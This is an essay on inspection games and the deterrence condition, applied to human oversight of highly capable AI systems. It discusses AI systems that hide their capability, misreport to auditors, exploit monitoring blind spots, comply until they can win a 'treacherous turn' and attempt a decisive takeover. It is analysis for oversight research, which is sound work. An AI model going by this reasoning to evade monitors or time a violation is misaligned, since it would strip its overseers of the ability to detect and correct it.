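# Why inspection may fail to deter when the gain is vast and no penalty can be enforced, and what detection is still worth

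## The deterrence condition in inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party, the inspector, checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps to a set of rules. The inspectee is bound by the rules but may gain by breaking them in secret. The inspector has too few people, instruments or visits to check everything. The two parties may be a ticket inspector and a passenger, a tax auditor and a taxpayer, or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a state whose nuclear facilities it visits. Analysts use the model to work out how often and when the inspector should check so that the inspectee prefers to comply.

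That preference depends on an inequality called the deterrence condition, which requires that the inspectee do at least as well by complying as by violating, after weighing the gain against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Researchers now apply the same inequality to AI systems, with humans or human-controlled software as the inspectors. The condition is hard to meet when a system is far more capable than its inspectors, because one violation could bring it a great deal and humans might be unable to punish it afterwards.

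### From test bans to AI systems

Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, credit the original game to Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, and its more general treatment to the Israeli mathematician Michael Maschler. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products coming off an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a test ban needed visits to suspicious sites, but visits also gave each side a chance to spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, according to War on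 the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

Dresher's game has several periods and fewer inspections than periods. The inspectee can violate in at most one period, and it sees each inspection as it happens, so it always knows how many remain. An inspection in the same period as a violation always catches it. In the smallest case, there are two periods and one inspection. Suppose the gain and the penalty are both 1, and the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability p. An inspectee who violates in the first period can expect (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. An inspectee who waits gets 1 if the inspection has been used, because the second period is then safe. Otherwise it gets 0, because the inspector will certainly come in the second period and the inspectee will comply. Waiting is therefore worth p. The two options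 are equal at p = 1/3, so the inspector should save the inspection for the second period two times out of three. This agrees with the general solution for any number of periods and inspections in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016).

Later work on inspection games followed the arms control treaties. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes three periods. Work up to 1968 dealt with a test ban. The problems then came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the statistics of measuring nuclear material became prominent. From 1985, the work dealt with agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

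The model applies to AI only if the AI may act strategically. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection games from quality control, where faults occur at random and nobody tries to hide them. Quality control suits a program that errs at random, but a system that behaves well where it expects a check and differently elsewhere is an inspectee. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of punishment, to a pair of language models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer on for a closer check that uses more resources.

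An analyst can use the model without believing that a particular system is plotting. Arms-control officials used to object that game theorists assumed states would cheat on treaties they had ratified. Avenhaus (2004) replied in *Applications of Inspection Games* that to show compliance is the inspectee's best choice, an analyst has to work out what the alternatives would bring.

### The inspector announces a rate

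The deterrence condition is easiest to see when the inspector moves first. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce the inspection probabilities in advance, an arrangement game theorists call inspector leadership. The inspectee cannot make a similar announcement, because it has promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to break its word.

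The inspector commits to an inspection rate, for instance by using a roulette wheel whose odds the inspectee can verify. The inspectee learns the rate but cannot predict any single visit. Its best choice is to violate below a certain rate and comply above it. At exactly that rate, the two choices are worth the same to it. Von Stengel argues that the only stable outcome has the inspectee complying at that rate, because the inspector could always announce a slightly higher one, which would make compliance strictly better.

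In the two-period example, an inspectee who knows that the rate is one third complies in the first period. It violates in the second only if the inspector has already used the visit, which happens one time in three. The visit therefore deters violations until it is used, and the inspector gains from announcing the rate. If neither side commits to a strategy, both have to randomise, and some violations occur even while the inspector has visits left.

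The inspectee must believe the announcement, but the announcement covers only how often the inspector will look, not whether anyone would carry out the penalty after a violation.

### Gain kept and gain forfeited

Let the payoff from complying be zero, G the gain from a violation, F the penalty, and p the probability that the inspector detects the violation and responds in time. The deterrence condition then takes one of two forms, depending on whether a violator who is caught keeps the gain.

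A passenger who rides without a ticket saves the fare whether or not an inspector turns up. If one does, she pays a fine as well. Violating is worth G − pF to her, and this is no better than zero when

p × F ≥ G, or p ≥ G/F.

With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 euros, inspectors have to check one ride in twenty to deter fare dodging. Avenhaus derives this rule for the Munich transport system and reports that the city's actual figures came close to it. The city treasurer was still unhappy, because in 1997 fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Part of Avenhaus's explanation is that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors and get away before the check. Deterrence depends on the probability of being caught, p, which for these passengers is lower than the share of rides that inspectors check.

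A smuggler's position is different, since customs officers who find the goods also seize them. The smuggler then enjoys the gain only if the officers miss the goods, so smuggling is worth (1 − p)G − pF, and this is no better than zero when

p ≥ G/(G + F).

For goods worth 1,000 and a fine of 4,000, the threshold is 1,000/5,000, or 20 percent. If the smuggler could keep the goods and just pay the fine, it would be 25 percent. The gap widens as the gain grows. If the goods are worth 10,000 and the fine stays the same, officers who seize the goods need to catch about 71 percent of shipments to deter smuggling. Without seizure, no detection rate deters, because a smuggler caught every time still gains 6,000. A penalty smaller than the gain can deter only if detection also takes the gain away.

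Avenhaus uses the forfeited form for a state under an arms-control treaty, which gains from a violation only if it goes undetected and otherwise suffers a sanction. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) uses the same form but allows for inspections that miss violations. If an inspection finds a violation only half the time, the officers in the first smuggling example must inspect 40 percent of shipments to reach the 20 percent chance of detection they need. If it finds a violation less than one time in five, even inspecting every shipment is not enough.

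When the gain from a violation grows until an inspector stops it, deterrence depends on how soon the violation is detected. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a facility that is inspected thoroughly at the end of, say, a year divided into four equal periods, with one surprise visit at the end of one of the first three. The operator gains a fixed amount for each period that a violation goes undetected and incurs a fixed sanction when it is detected. Without the surprise visit, the sanction must exceed four periods' worth of gain to deter a violation. With a visit timed at random with well-chosen probabilities, and assuming it always detects a violation already under way, the sanction need only exceed about 1.83 periods' worth.

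### The general threshold

Both forms are cases of one formula. Let W be the inspectee's payoff from a violation that succeeds, V its payoff from continued compliance, and L its payoff if it violates and the inspector catches it. Violating brings W with probability 1 − p and L with probability p. Complying brings V. The inspectee does at least as well by complying when

V ≥ (1 − p)W + pL.

Moving the terms around gives p(W − L) ≥ W − V. The smallest p that satisfies this is the deterrence threshold:

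p* = (W − V)/(W − L).

With V = 0, W = G and L = −F, the threshold is the smuggler's G/(G + F). If a caught violator keeps the gain, L is G − F and the threshold is the passenger's G/F. The formula assumes that W > V > L. If W is below V, the inspectee has nothing to gain from a violation and needs no inspector. If L is at least V, the threshold is 1 or more.

| | The inspectee is a state under a treaty | The inspectee is an AI system |
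|---|---|---|
| W | The weapon or the lead that it sought, completed in secret | The outcome that the system aims at, reached outside human control |
| V | Security and trade under the treaty, while the other parties also comply | What the system achieves within the rules, including the risk that humans retrain it or shut it down anyway |
| L | Sanctions, isolation, perhaps an attack, and the loss of the secret programme | Shutdown, retraining or tighter limits, so far as humans can impose them |
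| p | The chance that inspectors find the violation and other states respond in time | The chance that humans or their monitoring software notice the violation and stop it in time |

For states, these quantities are political judgments that vary from one state to another. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA administrators once wanted to use a single detection probability for states with quite different incentives. The American statistician Carl A. Bennett commented that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

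The threshold can also be modest where compliance is worth a lot. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models countries that agree to restrain their AI development and may secretly push ahead. In one worked case, a 32 percent chance of detection in time to respond is enough to make cheating and cooperating equally attractive, and inspectors reach it even though they take about 31 months on average to make a finding. A country that cheated at that threshold would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The condition assumes that a party calculates correctly, so it gives little protection against one that miscalculates or whose payoffs the inspector has misjudged.

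Applying the model to an AI requires defining its payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues cautiously say that a system has an incentive towards some behaviour only in the sense that the training signal makes the behaviour more likely. L is then a lower reward that the trainers choose. Their solver gets the benefit of a persuasive wrong answer whether or not the auditor looks, so the audit threshold, like the passenger's, is the benefit divided by the gap between the reward for a good answer and the punishment for a bad one that the auditor catches. They built a training method on this model, with rewards that change as the solver and auditor adapt, and tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. Hallucinations on programming benchmarks fell by as much as 52 percent. This supports the logic, but under very favourable conditions. The violation is a faulty piece of code, the trainers apply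 the penalty by changing the model's weights directly, and no wrong answer can stop them from doing so.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) instead uses the smuggler's form of the condition, for an AI agent that proposes actions and may misreport whether they comply with the rules. An audit that catches the misreport also blocks the action, so the agent loses the gain. The paper's payoffs also include the effort of producing an honest or a false report. Under these payoffs, the auditor should need a lower detection rate when a lie takes more effort than an honest report, but the printed inequality has the sign of the effort term reversed.

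The other way to read W, V and L is as the values that an AI with aims of its own would place on the outcomes. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an aligned AI, one whose aims coincide with human interests, as losing more by confronting humans than it could possibly gain. Such an AI has W below V and cooperates however likely humans are to shut it down.

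V depends partly on what the humans do. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), humans halt any AI they know to be highly capable, because they cannot tell whether it is aligned and the odds are bad. An AI that shows its capability honestly therefore gets nothing. One that hides it loses a small amount by hiding, but if caught is otherwise no worse off than the honest one. Hiding is worthwhile unless the detection rate reaches 1 minus the ratio of that loss to the prize, so if the loss is one percent of the prize, evaluators must catch 99 percent of cases. In this model the aligned AI hides too, since honesty would get it halted. The threshold is so high mainly because the humans have made compliance worth nothing.

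### The argument against inspection

Put a far more capable AI into the formula as the inspectee, and an argument against inspecting it follows in a few lines.

1. The gain from a successful violation is vast. W lies so far above V that p* is close to 1, and no inspector detects violations that reliably.
2. The violation may be decisive, meaning that once it is complete humans can neither reverse it nor punish it. Detection counts only within the response window, the time between the start of the violation and the point after which a response no longer helps.
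3. Humans could not punish the AI anyway, or would not. They have no credible sanction, that is, no penalty that they are able to impose and would still choose to impose once the violation has happened. So L is hardly lower than V.
4. Therefore inspection does not deter.
5. Therefore inspection is worthless.
6. Therefore the AI will violate.

The premises about vast gains and missing sanctions depend on each other more than the list suggests. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by W − V gives

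p* = 1/(1 + (V − L)/(W − V)),

so the threshold depends only on the ratio of what the inspectee would lose if caught to what it would gain if not. A vast gain leaves p* moderate if the loss is equally vast. With a loss a hundred times smaller than the gain, p* is 99 percent. And if humans can stop a violation but can impose no loss at all, L equals V and p* is 1 however small the gain, in which case the vastness of the gain adds nothing to the argument. The premise about decisive violations works on the other side of the inequality, by lowering the p that inspectors can actually reach.

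Some of the models that reach hopeful results assume that penalties can be enforced. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), in which penalties favour compliant AI systems over others within a certain band, assumes that humans keep the ability to evaluate AI behaviour and enforce penalties. Whether they would keep it over a system much more capable than its overseers is the point in dispute.

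If the first three premises hold fully, inspection fails to deter, at least when the AI chooses by expected payoff. Concluding that inspection is worthless requires the further premise that deterrence is its only purpose, which people who design inspections have never believed. Avenhaus gives the inspector two aims, to deter a violation and, if one happens anyway, to detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. The second aim remains when the first fails, and its value depends on what humans can do with the knowledge.

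The prediction that the AI will violate assumes that fear of getting caught was the AI's only reason to comply, not that inspection is worthless. That assumption is at least doubtful for existing inspectees. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on verification, observes that in practice the inspectee behaves legally in the vast majority of cases. Inspection may explain some of that record, but so may the fact that many states never wanted what was forbidden, and the record alone cannot show how much each contributed.

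The argument depends largely on what W, V and L count. If they count only resources and penalties, it is easy to accept that almost any capable AI has a vast gain available, but it doesn't follow that the AI will violate, because it may care about other things. If they count everything the AI cares about, the conclusion does follow for a system that maximises its expected payoff. But the premise that the gain is vast is then a claim about that particular system's aims, which can't be established just by showing that the system is very capable.

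## When the gain from a violation is very large

If the penalty is fixed, the deterrence threshold rises with the gain. Suppose the penalty F is 90. Once the gain G exceeds 90, no detection rate deters an inspectee who would keep the gain if caught. For one who would forfeit it, the threshold approaches 100 percent as G grows.

| Gain from the violation | Threshold if a caught violator forfeits the gain | Threshold if a caught violator keeps it |
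|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 90 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 91.7% | no rate deters |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | no rate deters |

Avenhaus writes the forfeited form in terms of the chance that inspectors miss a violation, which must stay below 1/(1 + G/F). This is close to F/G when the gain is much larger than the penalty, so each tenfold rise in the gain cuts the permitted miss rate to about a tenth. Inspectors may miss one violation in twelve when the gain is 1,000, and one in about 11,000 when it is 1,000,000. The required detection rate stays below 100 percent as long as the gain is finite and there is some penalty. But an inspector would struggle to show that a method misses fewer than one violation in 11,000, because 95 percent confidence would take about 33,000 staged violations, all of them detected.

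### Blind spots

Some violations may leave no trace that a given method can detect. A method that cannot detect 5 percent of violations never catches more than 95 percent, however often inspectors use it. If a detected violator faces a penalty of 90 and forfeits the gain, this method deters violations with gains up to 19 × 90, or 1,710. Two checks that each miss 5 percent independently would together miss 0.25 percent, which raises the limit to 35,910. If both checks miss the same violations, the limit stays at 1,710.

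The figure of 5 percent also assumes that the inspectee can't tell which violations the method misses. An inspectee that can tell will choose one of those and have no chance of being caught. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, point out that the inspectee chooses both whether to violate and what the evidence will look like if it does. An error rate measured on ordinary violations may therefore be a poor guide to how often the method misses violations designed to evade it, and a more capable inspectee is more likely to find a violation that the method misses.

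Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, model an inspector with a total budget and a cap on spending at each of several sites. The inspectee can violate at one site and keeps the gain. They prove that if the cap at any site is below the ratio of gain to penalty there, the inspectee violates and expects a profit, no matter how large the total budget.

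For example, suppose the penalty for a violation is 90 at each of two sites, and the gain is 10 at the first and 60 at the second. Deterrence at the second site requires inspecting two times out of three. If the agreement allows inspectors in only half the time, a violation there has an expected value of 60 − 45 = 15. Tripling the number of inspectors would not change this, because the agreement limits their access. An AI system with one unmonitored channel would present the same problem, even if its overseers watched every other channel closely.

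### What near-certain detection costs

Inspectors can raise the detection rate by acting on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms. Suppose an inspector combines the evidence into one suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Scores for compliant and violating inspectees follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the violators' mean is two standard deviations higher. To catch 99 percent of violators, the inspector must set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the violators' mean. That is 0.33 standard deviations below the compliant mean, so about 63 percent of compliant inspectees set off an alarm. If the means are three standard deviations apart, about 25 percent do.

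The larger the gain, the more false alarms the inspector must accept to deter a violation. At three standard deviations, the 91.7 percent detection needed for a gain of 1,000 comes with about 5 percent false alarms, while the 99.99 percent needed for a gain of 1,000,000 comes with about 77 percent. Most alarms may then be false even with a fairly good test. If one inspectee in a hundred violates, and the inspector catches 99 percent of violators but also raises an alarm on 25 percent of those who comply, about 96 percent of the alarms are false.

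Punishing those inspectees lowers V, the payoff from compliance, and with it the reason to comply. Let a be the probability of a false alarm and f what it costs an innocent inspectee. Complying is now worth −af instead of zero, and Avenhaus's condition for deterrence becomes

p ≥ (G + af)/(G + F).

If the inspector can't tell false alarms from true ones, f equals F, and a penalty deters only through the extra risk of punishment from violating, p − a. With 99 percent detection and a penalty of 90, an inspector who never raises a false alarm can deter gains up to 8,910. That limit falls to about 6,660 at a false-alarm rate of 25 percent and about 3,260 at 63 percent. To deter a gain of 1,000,000 with the curves three standard deviations apart, the inspector would have to punish about 90 percent of the inspectees who comply.

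The usual remedy is to investigate an alarm before punishing. Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm harms the inspectee less than a detected violation does, and Rothenstein and Zamir assume that a further inquiry always settles whether an alarm was justified. This works for innocent inspectees, but the inquiry must then be nearly perfect. If investigators wrongly clear one violator in a hundred, they can detect at most 99 percent of violations, however sensitive the first alarm was. False alarms can also reveal information to the inspectee. In Rothenstein and Zamir's game, a plant operator who hears a false alarm violates at once, because the inspector has used up the only inspection.

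False alarms also weaken the inspector's motive to check. If every inspectee complied, every alarm would be false, and an inspector who loses something from each one would do better to stop checking. Inspectees would then start violating again. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to credibly announce the alarm line and always inspect. The best line is the one with the fewest false alarms that still makes compliance worthwhile. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) reaches a similar result for lenders and others who audit what applicants report. Overall welfare rises with more auditing until the audits just deter cheating, then falls because further audits only add false accusations. Deterrence produces few false alarms when the gain from violating is small, but a vast gain requires detection at a level where each extra point adds many.

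### Bombs in shipping containers

Fear that terrorists might ship a nuclear weapon to the United States led to demands that officials inspect every container. Haphuriwat and colleagues (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, used public data to ask whether inspecting only some of them could deter such an attempt. They concluded that it could in theory, but perhaps not in practice unless the United States also made a credible threat of costly retaliation. Without that threat, officials would probably have to inspect every container.

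*Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) lists the estimates behind this result. A successful attack causes $3 trillion of damage, which is the smuggler's gain in the model, while acquiring and smuggling a weapon costs between $500 million and $1 billion. If the smuggler stands to lose only the cost of the attempt, then even at $1 billion the probability of detection needed to deter is 1 − 1/3,000, or 99.97 percent. With perfect detectors, officials could leave only 4,000 of 12 million containers unchecked. If the detectors missed one bomb in a hundred, checking every container would not deter the smuggler.

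Retaliation changes this mostly by making success less attractive. If retaliation for a successful attack costs the smuggler $2.98 trillion, success is worth only $20 billion before the cost of the attempt, and the threshold falls to 95 percent. Adding a $50 billion penalty for a foiled attempt lowers it to about 27 percent. But the threat to retaliate for a successful attack depends on the United States still being able to do so afterward, and a decisive violation would by definition prevent that.

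The model also treats each dollar of damage as a dollar of gain to the smuggler. Nobody knows whether a terrorist group would value $3 trillion of damage three thousand times as much as $1 billion, and the threshold depends heavily on that assumption.

### The size of the prize and its utility

W, V and L in the formula are utilities, numbers that represent how an inspectee ranks outcomes and gambles between them. They need not rise in proportion to resources. Suppose an inspectee ends up with 10 units of resources if it complies, 1,000,000 if a violation succeeds and nothing if the inspector catches it. The threshold depends on how the inspectee values additional units.

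| Utility of x units of resources | Threshold for a prize of 1,000,000 | Threshold for a prize of one trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 99.999% | above 99.9999999% |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + x) | 83% | 91% |
| Bounded: x/(x + 10) | 50% | 50% |

The prize of 1,000,000 gives the logarithmic inspectee less than six times the utility of complying, and a prize a million times larger gives only twice the utility of the original prize. The bounded inspectee always prefers more, but its utility never exceeds 1, and complying already gives it 0.5.

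A bound alone doesn't guarantee a low threshold, because it also depends on how much the inspectee gets by complying. If complying brought the bounded inspectee 0.1 units instead of 10, the threshold would be 99 percent, and if it brought 90 units, the threshold would be 10 percent.

Comparing expected values can't show whether inspection would deter if the gain from a violation is infinite, as it might be for an AI that could escape human control and pursue its aims for ever. Any chance of success would outweigh any finite payoff, so only certain detection would deter if complying had a finite payoff. But complying would also have infinite expected value if it left any chance of the same gain later, perhaps because humans hand over control voluntarily. A one-in-a-million chance of an infinite gain also has the same expected value as a near-certain one, so the inspectee would have no reason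 to prefer a plan that would probably succeed to one that would almost certainly fail.

The standard theory of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, excludes this case with an axiom called continuity. Under this axiom, if an inspectee prefers W to V and V to L, then some gamble between W and L with less than a 100 percent chance of L is no better to it than V. Its threshold is therefore always below 100 percent, though possibly only just below.

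An AI might violate the axiom by putting one aim absolutely above everything else. It would then do whatever made that aim most likely, and its threshold would be 1 minus the chance of achieving the aim by complying. If that chance were 20 percent, detecting 80 percent of violations would remove its reason to violate. If the chance were zero, detection would have to be certain.

### AI systems trained to avoid risk

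If the threshold depends on the shape of the utility curve, developers might try to choose that shape. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each additional resource less than the one before. It recommends a curve with constant absolute risk aversion, such as 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the system's wealth in dollars. On this curve, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $394 has a utility of 0.98, and the whole universe has a utility of no more than 1.

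Their main example is an AI that has a 50 percent chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails. If it valued resources linearly, it would comply only for more than half the universe. With the curved utility, it would comply for about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51 percent chance that humans would pay. Its expected utility from complying is then 0.51 × 0.98, or 0.50, so it complies if a takeover has at least a 50 percent chance of failing. If it were sure of the payment, that threshold would be 2 percent. The size of the universe no longer affects the choice, and the AI in effect compares its chance of getting paid with its chance of taking over.

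By the same comparison, the proposal fails when an AI is surer of a violation succeeding than of being paid, because no payment will then make it comply. Forethought's researchers concede that this could be true of extremely powerful systems. They place their hopes in earlier, less powerful ones, which would fear that an apparent opportunity was a test and could help humans align later systems.

Developers would also have to teach risk aversion with small gambles, since they cannot safely offer a real chance of taking over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested how far such training carries over. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to avoid risk at low stakes and then gave it choices with astronomically high stakes. It chose a safe option called "Cooperate" 2 percent of the time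 before training and about 70 percent of the time after training with the two best methods. It chose that option 52 percent of the time after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 percent of the time when the researchers adjusted its internal activations while it ran.

The effect extended at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude and appeared in other small models, so what the models learned was not tied to the amounts used in training. But a failure rate of about 30 percent is far too high for a safeguard, as the researchers say. The high-stakes gambles were also hypothetical, and a small model's answers are weak evidence about a system that believes it could really win. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* said they would be surprised if current techniques produced risk aversion that lasted into superintelligence. The reply was that the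 authors are also unsure, but think the chance is good enough to make the method worth pursuing as one line of defence.

Too much risk aversion creates a different problem. Forethought's researchers compare a 51 percent chance of getting $394 for cooperating with a 99 percent chance of successfully stealing $10. An AI with the curve above would cooperate, but a much more risk-averse one would steal the $10. Inspectors would then need to worry less about an attempted takeover and more about frequent petty theft.

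Risk aversion favours compliance only where compliance is the safer choice. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* pointed out that the developer is a constant danger to the AI, since an error or a change of policy could leave it with nothing. This risk accumulates over time, while an escape attempt risks detection only once. A 0.1 percent daily chance of such a loss, for example, accumulates to about 31 percent over a year. The reply was that an AI with this curve cares mostly about its next $400. At $10 a day it would earn that in 40 days, when the accumulated risk is only about 4 percent.

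The reply works for the proposed curve but not for every risk-averse AI, because one that valued the distant future would give the accumulated risk much more weight. Another commenter argued that an AI might expect rival systems to seize power soon, which would make waiting the more dangerous choice. A third case is a winner-take-all conflict, in which modest resources are worth almost nothing. The authors accept that the AI would then care only about winning, but answer that even a small chance of modest resources being useful would restore its caution. This is plausible if the AI believes it has some such use for them, but to be sure of that, humans would have to know its beliefs as well as its utility curve.

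### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Developers could also satisfy an AI's easily satisfied wishes. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* focuses on an AI that largely wants to help and can't yet plausibly overpower its developers, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy. If developers satisfied that drive whether or not the AI gamed its score, it would have nothing to gain by gaming it. For that wish, W would equal V and the threshold would be zero. The proposal would remove a small, frequent temptation, but it isn't presented as a way to deal with an AI that has a vast gain within reach.

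The main objection is that one insatiable preference is enough to spoil the arrangement. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligence, makes this point by comparing AI to people. A person may need only so much oxygen but still want to keep improving the world, so their preferences as a whole can't be satisfied.

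The arithmetic supports this for a wish that grows in proportion to the inspectee's resources. If the bounded inspectee from the table also has such a wish, with a weight of only one millionth per unit, the threshold rises from 50 to 75 percent for a prize of 1,000,000. For a prize of one trillion, it exceeds 99.9999 percent.

But a wish can be insatiable and still have a bounded value. The value of the first wish, x/(x + 10), always rises with more resources but never exceeds 1. If the second wish had a similar shape and the same limit, the two together could push the threshold no higher than 75 percent, however large the prize. The objection therefore holds only if the value of some wish grows without limit as resources grow, which is a stronger claim than that the AI always wants more.

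The website's other example is a person who sees an easy opportunity to get vastly more wealth and takes it. Because the opportunity is easy, p is close to zero, and an inspectee that wants even slightly more will violate whatever the shape of its curve. Bounded goals make the threshold achievable for an inspector, but someone still has to inspect.

Whether a highly capable AI would keep bounded goals is a separate dispute. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, predicts that it would not, because a plan structure that pushes the world in one direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes a little and then stops. Forethought's researchers think their curve's simplicity might help it generalise. Zhang and colleagues found that a model can carry a bounded preference some distance beyond its training, but no experiment so far has involved a system capable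 enough to test the prediction.

### States racing to superintelligence

States may also misjudge the gain. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument assumes that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating.

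On their account, a state must avoid three dangers to benefit from the gain. Rivals that expect to lose their nuclear deterrent have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that can overpower the armies of great powers also threatens the developers' own state if they lose control of it. If they keep control, the people who run the system gain so much power at home that democratic checks would probably not survive.

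These dangers lower W, the payoff from breaking an agreement not to race. Suppose the prize is worth 100, compliance is worth zero, and failure at any of the three points is worth −100. If the state has a 70 percent chance of getting past each danger, it wins the prize about 34 percent of the time, and W is about −31. Racing is then worse than complying even if nobody detects it. If the chance is 90 percent each time, W is about 46, and deterrence is necessary. The result depends on probabilities that Katzke and Futerman mostly leave open, and they explicitly take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

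Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. An inspector can then help by reassuring both sides, even with modest detection. This depends on leaders seeing the dangers as Katzke and Futerman do. A government that is confident of controlling its system may count only the military advantage, and a ruler may welcome the concentration of power that citizens would fear. The critique also adopts the racing advocates' assumption of a decisive advantage without testing it, so it can't show that the advantage is real.

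The argument is less reassuring when the inspectee is an AI system. Loss of human control is a danger to a state that races, but it is what an AI that wants to escape control would achieve through a successful violation.

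## When one violation cannot be undone

A decisive violation can be neither reversed nor punished. Even an enormous violation may allow both. If a bank employee moves a billion dollars into a private account, a court can freeze the account and the police can arrest the employee. An irreversible violation may still be punishable. A plant manager who poisons a lake may ruin it for good, but a court can still fine the company.

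Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a similar line between the dangers of AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. They think humanity could probably survive the wars, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police states that advanced AI might cause. They treat an AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity as a different kind of danger, because nobody would be able to correct the mistake afterwards.

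When a violation can become decisive, only the chance of detecting it before then helps deter it. Suppose an inspector has a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a violation, however long ago it began. The chance of discovery within five years is 99.8 percent, which would worry most tax evaders because they can still be fined or imprisoned. But if the violation becomes decisive after three months, only the 27 percent chance of discovering it in that time counts.

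### Losing the other side's cooperation

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly often keep their word even though nobody can fine them. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year to each side and has a 90 percent chance each year of continuing into the next. The relationship is then worth 10 in total. A party that could seize 5 at once, but would lose all later cooperation, does better by keeping its word. The other side can punish a violation just by ending cooperation, which is usually easy and often in its interest.

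This works only if the violator still wants something that the other side can withhold. After a decisive violation, it either wants nothing more from the other side or can take what it wants. A potential violator therefore weighs 10 over time against the value of complete control, instead of against 5 now, and there is no later round in which anyone can retaliate.

Future cooperation still matters to an inspectee whose violation might fail. If a successful violation is worth 100, a failed one nothing and continued cooperation 10, deterrence requires a 90 percent chance of stopping the violation. If cooperation is worth 50, it requires a 50 percent chance. A longer or more valuable relationship therefore helps the inspector even when the violation would be decisive, but only if there is a real chance of stopping it.

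### Complying until it can win

The inspectee's chance of success may also rise over time. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued compliance at 30. An attempt today would have a 20 percent chance of success, so it is worth 20 and the AI complies. In two years the chance will be 95 percent, so an attempt will be worth 95 and the AI will violate, although its aims and the inspectors' methods have not changed.

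In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn," in which an AI whose aims conflict with those of humans cooperates while it is weak and strikes when it is strong enough to win. Its good record is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is waiting to strike. If a waiting AI would behave perfectly in testing 99 percent of the time, and any other AI always would, the inspector should still put the chance at 9.9 percent after a perfect test record.

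One objection is that hiding an aim takes skill, and an AI may have the aim before it has the skill. Humans would then see clumsy attempts at deception or escape from weaker systems. This is plausible, but these attempts are useful warnings only if developers recognise them and correct the cause. If training merely removes the visible behaviour, the next system may look just as good as one whose aims have changed.

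Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers retrain and replace their systems. In the example, waiting two years is better than attempting a takeover today only if the AI has more than about a 21 percent chance (20 divided by 95) of surviving that long with its aims intact. An AI that expects to be replaced sooner might try early, despite poor odds. The objection is weaker if the AI expects its successors to share its aims, since it can leave the attempt to them.

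Another objection is that a single system may never be able to overpower everyone else. Capability might grow gradually and be spread across many systems, some of which help humans watch the others. This would make a sudden turn against humans less likely, but only if the systems don't cooperate against their overseers.

Bostrom's argument also can't show that a particular AI is waiting, since a loyal AI and a waiting one would have the same record. It shows only that good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. An inspector therefore needs the deterrence condition to hold at every date, even after the inspectee has become much better at evading detection.

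### Detection in time

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a violation that is much harder to respond to once it is complete. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms says inspections deter a state from acquiring material for a bomb through "the risk of early detection". It says the level of deterrence essentially cannot be quantified but should rise with the agency's ability to detect.

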